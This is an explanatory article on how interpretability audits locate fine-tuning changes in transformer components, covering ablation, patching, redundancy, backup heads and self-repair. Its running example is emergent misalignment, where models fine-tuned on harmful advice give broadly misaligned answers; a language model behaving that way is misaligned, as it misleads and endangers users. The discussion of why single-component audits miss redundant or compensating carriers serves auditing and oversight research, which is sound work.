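# Compensation and Redundancy in Component-Level Audits of Fine-Tuning

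## What a component-level audit of fine-tuning tries to show

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned general skills, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Developers use it to make language models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write in a particular style, but it can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. A component-level audit tries to explain such a change by locating it in the network. The auditor identifies parts of the network as the source of the new behaviour, then intervenes on them to see whether the behaviour goes away.

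For example, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports recommendations. Each resulting model gave misaligned answers to questions well outside its training subject, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir then scored 368 attention heads in each model and replaced the outputs of the top five with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. The test was small (nine prompts, sixteen answers to each), but the drops are large. Judging how much they explain requires knowing what an attention head is and what the audit claims about it.

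### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this type are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream z after layer l is

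z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(l) the output of its MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron).

The attention part consists of several heads; the Qwen model has 36 layers with 16 heads each. A head moves information between positions in the text. It assigns a weight to each earlier token, extracts some information from the stream at those tokens, and adds the weighted total to the stream at the current token. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer are independent and additive, so one can remove a single head from the sum without changing the others in that layer. The MLP part works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Heads and neurons both add a vector to the stream, so they have the same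 form to an auditor, and *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both as its basic units.

After the last layer, the model rescales (normalises) the residual stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Auditors often track the logit margin, which is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of a competing one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives because it is nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the margin adds 1 whatever the rest of the network has contributed. In contrast, raising a logit by 2 can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting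 probability.

The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a change to one layer's output alters the input of every later layer, and those layers process their input through non-linear functions. Removing one layer's output therefore changes the later terms in the sum too, so the final stream can't be calculated by subtracting that one term from the original sum.

### What fine-tuning changes

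In its simplest form, fine-tuning shows the model example answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. The survey *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the two main methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model to these comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

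Full fine-tuning can move every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + s·BA

Here B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small, and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank of 32 means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. Haseeb and Tahir used rank 32 and applied the corrections to both the attention and the MLP matrices. The low rank limits the form of each correction but doesn't confine the corrections to a few places, so after a run like this one, almost every head will differ at least slightly from its original version.

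### Three claims in one

The statement "these heads carry the new behaviour" bundles together three claims:

1. Training altered the component.
2. The alteration contributes to the new behaviour.
3. The alteration accounts for most of the new behaviour.

To show that training altered a component, an auditor needs both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that analyzing only the fine-tuned model may reveal what drives its answers but not whether that was already there before training. Comparing the two models is easy, but nearly every component changes a little, so an auditor may learn little from finding a change.

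"Altered" is also ambiguous. A head may produce different outputs because training changed its own weights, or only because it now receives different inputs from earlier components. Sun and colleagues tested both readings on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, using an instruction to answer in capital letters. When they copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, the important components were mostly heads in the middle layers. When they copied weights instead, they identified neurons in early layers, and the two lists overlapped only slightly. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their own test picks up differences that originate upstream of the five heads and does not isolate the weight updates responsible.

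The size of a component's change is a poor guide to its causal contribution. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. They found that how far a layer's attention patterns had shifted was only weakly related to how much its components mattered to the task. An auditor therefore has to intervene on the components and compare the result with a control, since intervening on any five heads might do some damage. As a control, Haseeb and Tahir replaced ten random sets of heads drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. In the finance and sports models, the random sets did not reduce misalignment at all. In the medical model, they reduced it from 38.9% to 33.5%, about a third of the drop that the selected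 heads produced, which makes the medical result weaker.

Whether the alteration accounts for most of the behaviour depends on how much of the behaviour remains when the alteration is undone. Replacing the five heads removed roughly three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models and about two fifths in the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir do not say that their sets of heads are complete, and the medical figure would be hard to reconcile with such a claim. "Accounts for" can also mean either that a component is enough to produce the new behaviour in the base model or that the fine-tuned model relies on it. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) test both for the stored record of earlier tokens that attention draws on. In a model trained to reply in German, the record was enough to produce the behaviour, and the fine-tuned model relied on it. In a Llama model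 trained to reason step by step even when told not to, the record was enough in the base model, but the fine-tuned model kept the habit without it. (The base model already had some tendency to reason this way, which makes the result harder to interpret.) Someone who tested only by removal would have concluded that the record did not matter.

### Ways of intervening on a component

Ablation replaces a component's output while the model runs. If c(x) is the output on input x, the common versions differ only in the replacement value c̃:

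- Zero ablation: c̃ = 0.
- Mean ablation: c̃ = the average of c over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation: c̃ = c(x′), the component's output on some other input x′ drawn at random.

All of these interventions leave the weights, the input and everything computed before the component unchanged, but everything computed afterwards can change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an intervention as replacing one variable's mechanism with a constant while keeping all other mechanisms the same. A later head therefore keeps its mechanism, meaning the function from its input to its output, but its output can change a great deal.

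The choice of replacement value can greatly change an ablation score. Later components may never have received a zero in training, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as the more aggressive option because it can disrupt those components even when the ablated one was irrelevant. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied, from spoofing, the insertion of false information by the replacement value. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences in which Mary and John go to the store, Mary gives away an apple, and the model must name John as the recipient. For the median component, the constant they found caused only 11% of the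 damage of zero ablation, 18% of that of resample ablation and 33% of that of mean ablation. An ablation score can therefore be much too high because it includes damage from the replacement value that is unrelated to the component's job.

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves activations from one run and writes them into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between these prompts finds the components that process the landmark, but misses those that only represent that the answer should be a place, since both prompts share that feature. Writing activations from the altered prompt into the normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Writing normal activations into the altered run shows which components are sufficient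 to restore it.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers seven instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. In one task, two multiple-choice prompts have the same options, but the correct option has a different letter in each. The experiment copies the outputs of a set of attention heads at the final token from one prompt to the other, and counts as a success if the model switches to the first prompt's letter. An audit of fine-tuning can instead copy these outputs between two models on a single prompt, as Haseeb and Tahir did.

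Patching takes a separate run for every component. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the effects at once, by multiplying the change in a component's output by the sensitivity of the measured result m to that output:

estimated change in m = (c̃ − c) · ∂m/∂c

Gradient estimates are much faster to compute than exact tests. Sun and colleagues, who apply the same idea to weights, needed about twenty days of computing to test the neurons of a 13-billion-parameter model exactly and 28 seconds to estimate the scores. The estimates are less accurate, and the two methods agreed on only 49% of the top thousand neurons. Gradients take account of later components, but only of their slope at the current operating point, so a neuron that is silent now and would fire after a large change contributes nothing to the estimate. Li and Janson call such measures inherently local for this reason. Li and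 colleagues, who used gradients of this kind as importance scores, checked them with actual patching and found that the connections they had identified mattered far more than random ones.

### Direct and total effect

A component can influence the output by two routes. It writes to the residual stream, and part of that write goes straight to the logits. Later components also take the write as input, and change their own outputs accordingly. Let w be the direction in the residual stream that raises the measured result m, with the final normalisation factor fixed at its value in the intact model. Then

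direct effect = w · (c − c̃)

total effect = m(intact) − m(c replaced by c̃, later components free to respond)

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple case in which the direct and total effects differ. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Suppose that logit is 3.0 in the intact model. Removing the head's write and freezing everything after it lowers the logit to 2.5, so the direct effect is 0.5. If the rest of the network is allowed to run instead, the logit drops only to 2.8, so the total effect is 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3, which is self-repair. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early head that writes nothing in the direction of the answer, but supplies information that a later head depends on, has a direct effect of zero and possibly a large total effect. McGrath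 and colleagues initially expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, which was reasonable because ablation removes the write and may also disrupt later components.

Ablation measures the total effect, and audits commonly infer that a component matters little if removing it changes little. In the example, that inference would put the head's contribution at 0.2 when it was supplying 0.5. The inference can also fail completely. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which component C is active if either A or B is. Removing only A or only B does nothing, although together they are the entire cause. (If C needs both A and B, removing either one reveals its effect.) If fine-tuning had created a redundant pair like this, an auditor who removed one component at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

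The same doubt applies to what an audit leaves unexplained. More than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained after its five heads were replaced. Other components may have been producing them all along, or may have contributed more once the five heads had reverted. The rate of 22.9% is compatible with either explanation.

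## Redundancy, dormant backups and compensation

Whether other components were active all along or only stepped in after a removal can be hard to tell, and a network with only two components is enough to show why. Call the components *a* and *b*, and let the output be

*y* = min(1, *a* + *b*)

The output is the sum of the components, capped at 1, where 1 means the behaviour is fully present and 0 means it is absent. Removing a component sets its value to zero.

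### Different arrangements, same output

When *a* = *b* = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either component leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing both reduces the output to 0. The components are redundant because both are active and either would be enough alone. There is no compensation, because neither component changes when the other is removed.

Gradient attribution also fails to detect the pair. With the sum at 2, a small change to either component leaves the output at the cap, so the gradient is zero and each component's attribution is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same network, with different labels, to show that removal and gradients can both underestimate the importance of inputs once the output has saturated.

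For a dormant backup, let *b* = 1 − *a*. In the intact network, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Removing *a* raises *b* to 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing *b* leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it to 0. The redundant pair gave the same results, so an auditor who had only these three removals couldn't tell the two networks apart. To distinguish them, the auditor can remove *a* while holding *b* at its intact value, which measures the direct effect of *a*. The output then falls to 0 in the backup network but stays at 1 in the redundant one.

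The gradient score in the backup network depends on how *b* switches on. If *b* rises smoothly as *a* falls, the two slopes cancel and *a* gets a score of zero. If *b* stays inactive until *a* drops below 0.5, nothing offsets a small decrease in *a*, so the gradient predicts that removing *a* would eliminate the whole output, even though removing it would still leave the output unchanged.

Compensation is the broader term and covers any change elsewhere that offsets a loss. The compensating component need not be dormant. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 − *a*, each contributes half of the output, and removing *a* doubles *b*. Compensation can also be partial. If *a* is 1 again and *b* = 0.7 × (1 − *a*), removing *a* lowers the output by 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups in language models seem to be lossy in this way, so ablation usually still reveals the main component but understates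 its importance.

In the last arrangement, *a* = *b* = 0.5 and neither component responds to the other. Removing either has an effect of 0.5 and removing both has an effect of 1, so the effects add and the total is merely spread across the components. If it were spread evenly across a hundred such components, removing any one would have an effect of only 0.01, which an auditor might mistake for redundancy. But these small effects still sum to the joint effect, while a redundant pair has a joint effect even though removing either component alone has none. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

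| Arrangement | Intact *a*, *b* | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Loss without both | Loss without *a*, holding *b* at its intact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lossy dormant backup | 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mere spread | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Some attribution methods avoid the zero scores. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages the slope as the components increase from zero to their actual values. It gives *a* and *b* 0.5 each in the redundant network, and Shrikumar and colleagues accept that it handles saturation but warn that it can mislead in other cases. However, it gives the same scores in the additive network, so an auditor with only these scores would not know whether removing *a* would halve the output or leave it unchanged.

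Spread does occur in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities, then tested all 4,096 combinations of them. Setting all twelve to zero cut the logit margin by 27%, and the sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the combinations almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). Yet replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about a particular capital. An auditor who finds that effects are additive therefore still has to find out what the components do.

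Whether components look redundant also depends on the scoring rule. If an auditor of the additive network counts the behaviour as present only when *y* = 1, removing either component eliminates it, so both look essential. If *y* = 0.5 is enough, the behaviour survives the loss of either one, so the pair looks redundant. A graded measure such as the logit margin avoids this problem, but an audit that counts misaligned answers, as Haseeb and Tahir's did, relies on yes-or-no judgements.

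### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied these cases long before anyone ablated a neural network. David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) covers in detail, starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Ablation applies the same test to a component.

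Overdetermination, which corresponds to the redundant network, is a problem for this test. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the shattering depends on neither throw. In preemption, which corresponds to the dormant backup, there is a second sufficient cause, but it never acts. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other shoot. The death doesn't depend on the shot, because the second assassin would otherwise have fired.

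Lewis dealt with the assassins by allowing causes to work through chains of dependence. Once the bullet is in flight, the second assassin has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet depends on the first assassin's aim, so a chain connects the first assassin to the death. No such chain runs from the second. In the backup network, the bullet in flight corresponds to the output of *a* after *b* has already responded to it. Deleting *a*'s output at that stage amounts to holding *b* at 0, and the behaviour disappears.

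More recent theories write each variable as an equation in the others and test a cause while holding certain variables fixed. Holding the backup at its actual value is enough for preemption, but not for overdetermination, where *b* is actually 1 and the output remains when *a* is removed. Christopher Hitchcock's 2001 version therefore also allows variables to be held at values they didn't actually take. With *b* set to 0, removing *a* eliminates the output. In an audit, measuring direct effects can expose a main component that has a dormant backup, but finding a redundant pair by removal requires removing both components.

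Unequal contributions are harder to classify. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which one dose of poison is fatal, Jane gives Bob half a dose, and Julie gives him a full one. A test from legal theory counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Jane fails this test because any sufficient set already includes Julie's full dose. Dyrkolbotn argues that Jane still contributed, and points out that her status under a leading formal definition by Joseph Halpern depends on Julie's options. Jane is not a cause if Julie could have given nothing, but she is part of the cause if Julie had to give at least half a dose.

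Auditors make a similar choice when they pick a replacement value. Suppose *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and the behaviour counts as present only at *y* = 1. Setting *b* to zero removes the behaviour whether or not *a* is present, but if *b* is set to an average of 0.5, the behaviour depends on *a*.

### What one-at-a-time tests miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited these problems from the counterfactual theory, and in particular that interventions on single components systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller imagines two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum activation, so that removing one hardly changes the third neuron's activation. The toy network supports his claim, since both members of the redundant pair score zero.

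Mueller also says that in preemption a simple ablation would find the main component and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup is lossy. With the 0.7 backup, removing *a* causes a drop of 0.3, which an auditor would notice, while *b* scores zero. With a complete backup, both score zero. Mueller suggests that backups may be easier to find because one can remove the components already discovered and search again, but a complete backup weakens this suggestion because the first search would find nothing to remove.

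Removing components one at a time lets the search finish but misses some components, and Mueller argues that these misses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, single removals will keep missing those kinds. An auditor usually wants assurance about one specific behaviour, and a good average detection rate doesn't provide it.

It is less clear how often redundancy of this sort arises. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of joint causes usually add. One reason to expect this is that the logit margin is nearly linear in the residual stream, so the effects of two heads that write directly to the answer will mostly add. Any cap on their combined effect has to come from a later non-linear component or from the scoring rule.

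*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a similar pattern in GPT-2, on the task of naming the recipient in sentences about Mary and John. Removing any one of three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of them mattered. But they lie end to end on one path, so they aren't parallel carriers like *a* and *b*. Guessing between the two names would score 50%, so removing a pair seems to push the model toward the wrong name, not just weaken its support for the right one.

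Mueller also argues that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had stayed put. The backup network has the same structure once *a* is removed. The output depends on *b* firing, and *b* fires only because *a* is missing, but the output would also have been 1 with *a* in place.

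A causal chain also fails in the redundant network. Removing *a* lowers the sum *s* = *a* + *b* from 2 to 1, and setting *s* to 0 would change the output, but removing *a* does not. Mueller suggests that such chains are safe when they pass through a bottleneck, a variable that carries all of the first component's influence. Here *s* is a bottleneck and the chain still fails, because *a* can only move *s* between 1 and 2, and the output changes only when *s* falls below 1. The conditions that Mueller cites from Halpern exclude this case, since they also require that the first variable can set the bottleneck to each of its possible values.

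So an auditor may show that a fine-tuned head changes a later head, and that the later head changes the answer, without showing that the fine-tuned head changes the answer. But an auditor who keeps only components with a measurable effect on the answer can miss earlier components that influence them. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that influence it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the answer, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and rising sequences.

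### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour appears with it alone. In the redundant network, each component is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the output is changed to min(*a*, *b*), again with both at 1, each component is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either one ends the behaviour, and restoring only one after both are removed does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that removal finds every component when all are needed, and restoration finds every component when any one is enough. In the additive network, each component is necessary for the full output and neither is sufficient for it, because removing one halves the output and restoring one after both are removed brings back only half.

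Both tests can miss a dormant backup. The activation of *b* in the intact network is 0, so copying that value into a network that has lost both components restores nothing. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into components that are normally inactive. Setting *b* to 1 restores the output, which shows that *b* could produce the behaviour, but not that it ever does so in ordinary use.

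### Several explanations of one behaviour

If *a* alone reproduces the output and *b* alone does too, there are at least two good explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links input to output. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

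The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which suggests that results from single-task networks may overstate the problem for models that do many things. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2. On the Mary-and-John task, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96 connections and each scored 100% in isolation. They argue that both are active in normal operation, unlike backups. But their controls suggest that the circuits are less independent than they sound. Deleting either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit was still in place. In the toy network,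 by contrast, *b* can still perform the whole task after *a* is deleted. The shared connections probably matter a great deal, because eleven connections appeared in every one of twenty such circuits, and those eleven alone scored over 90%.

Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. They conclude that the circuit search samples from many interchangeable circuits. An auditor who finds different heads in two fine-tuned models could be seeing the same kind of variation.

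Different sets of neurons can also each be enough to change an answer simply because the effect is spread across many neurons. Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from The Lion King to Simba to Scar, and overwrote twelve neurons so that the model stopped at Simba. Among the questions where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of the twelve could each switch the model's preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data. When a model only slightly prefers one answer, a small change can reverse that preference, so several small sets can each do so even if their effects simply add. The fact that each set can break an answer therefore doesn't mean that either could carry it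 without the other.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that predicts behaviour and allows control may be good enough, even if others exist. This is true for some audit claims. For example, replacing five heads in Haseeb and Tahir's finance model cut misaligned answers from about half to an eighth, and that result holds even if replacing other sets of heads would have done the same. One adequate explanation is also enough to show that particular components contribute to a behaviour.

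The reply fails for claims that depend on there being no alternatives. In the redundant network, "*a* produces the output" fully meets the standard of sufficiency, but deleting *a* leaves the output unchanged. An auditor must therefore rule out other components that carry a behaviour before claiming that removing certain heads will eliminate it or that a component is uninvolved. The same caution applies to predictions about new inputs. Mueller describes one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name countries. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, and an auditor who picked the wrong one would find out only when the questions changed.

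## Self-repair after heads or layers are removed

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first clear case of self-repair in a language model while checking for missing heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time.

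### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Early heads detect that one name, John, has occurred twice. Heads in the middle layers use this signal to steer later heads away from John. Three "name-mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring each head's effect on the logits, excluding effects that pass through other heads.

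They then ablated all three name movers at once to see whether any similar heads were left. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who should receive the drink. The logit margin fell by only 5%. When they measured the heads again in the ablated model, others had taken over the copying. They picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name-mover heads.

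Of these eight heads, four behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, two copied both names equally, and two followed the subject, John. Wang and colleagues describe the cut-off for including a head as arbitrary. Some of the recovery also came from two "negative" heads that had pushed against the right name in the intact model. After the ablation, both pushed against it less, and one began to support it.

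A test of sufficiency would not have revealed the backups. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin when it ran alone, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. Even the larger circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original margin. (*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) has since developed a way to recover such backups by ablating heads together.)

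### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a larger model on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads, replacing a layer's output with outputs from other prompts, and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

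For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted it was removed.

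The total compensation is the sum of the changes in direct effect across all later layers. It was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. An ablation score for such a layer would show less than a third of its original contribution.

The relationship was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost effect it restored. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers having a weaker effect, so it doesn't fit well with the idea of a new head replacing the old one.

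McGrath and colleagues call this easing off a reduction in erasure, and they use a small model to distinguish it from repair in the stricter sense. In the model, one component writes *x*, which equals the input *u* when the network is intact. A later component adds *f*, so the output is *y* = *x* + *f*.

- Erasure: *f* = −*x*. The output is always 0.
- Repair: *f* = 0 while *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* once *x* is gone. The output is always *u*.

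Removing *x* doesn't change the output of either network. In the erasure network, *x* never reached the output, while in the repair network, *x* produced the whole output until it was removed and a substitute took over. An auditor who sees only that the total effect is zero can't tell the two cases apart.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the negative heads in GPT-2 small do, focusing on head 7 in layer 10. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the word in the text and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head did apart from this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. The head improves the model's predictions overall, even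 though it lowers the logit of the right answer in the IOI task.

Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. The name movers predict Mary, so the negative heads lower Mary's logit. If an experimenter ablates the name movers, the negative heads have little left to suppress, and Mary's logit recovers. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of the self-repair by dividing the change in its contribution to the margin by the sum of all such changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

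Negative heads attend more to a name that the name movers are predicting and lower its logit. Backup heads attend less to such a name but raise the logit of whatever they attend to, so removing the name movers shifts both kinds of head in favour of Mary. The evidence mostly suggests that backup heads do not respond to the prediction of Mary itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that points toward Mary's logit, most backup heads behaved almost as before, so something else in that output must hold them back in the intact model.

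The 39% figure applies to one task in one small model, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that opposition already present in the intact model explains self-repair much more generally.

### Single heads on ordinary text

These early experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla study removed entire layers. Self-repair might have been specific to those prompts, or might have occurred only after unusually heavy damage. Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating individual heads on general text in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B. For most of the smaller models, they used a million tokens of Pythia's training text. They used resample ablation for the main measurements.

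They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. A replacement output taken from unrelated text usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token, so ΔDE is roughly minus the original direct effect. If a helpful head's removal costs more than its direct effect, the formula gives a negative number. Rushing and Nanda treat that as breakage further down the network.

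A typical head matters on only a small share of tokens, so the researchers averaged their measurements over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on this measure. Self-repair is therefore not just an artifact of narrow prompts or of removing whole layers.

The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still lowered the correct logit by a small but noticeable amount. It was also erratic. The model could recover almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, where it did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of removing it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported is the slope of a line fitted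 across many factual prompts, and using it to correct a particular head's score on a particular prompt would be a mistake.

### Repair by normalisation

Some of the repair came from the final normalisation step, although Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. This step divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to the stream's size. A head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when the head and other components all favour the same token. Removing the head therefore tends to shrink the stream, which makes the new factor *S′* smaller than *S*. Dividing by a smaller factor increases every remaining contribution.

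For a head with nothing after it except normalisation, they derive

Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S′*) · ΔDE

where ΔDE uses the original factor *S*. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes *S*/*S′* equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Self-repair is −0.31 − (−0.5) = 0.19. A 2% change in scale has made up nearly two fifths of the head's contribution, and no other head or neuron has responded at all. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, and the ablation would make a helpful head look harmful.

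Pythia models allow a clean test of this because the attention and MLP parts of each layer run in parallel, so only normalisation follows a head in the last layer. For one such head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor, and auditors can easily do either.

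Normalisation's general contribution to self-repair is less certain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They sometimes describe this as 30% of self-repair, but the figure is a share of the direct effect. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100% to limit the influence of extreme results. They acknowledge that the average could therefore also be 30% if normalisation restored the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

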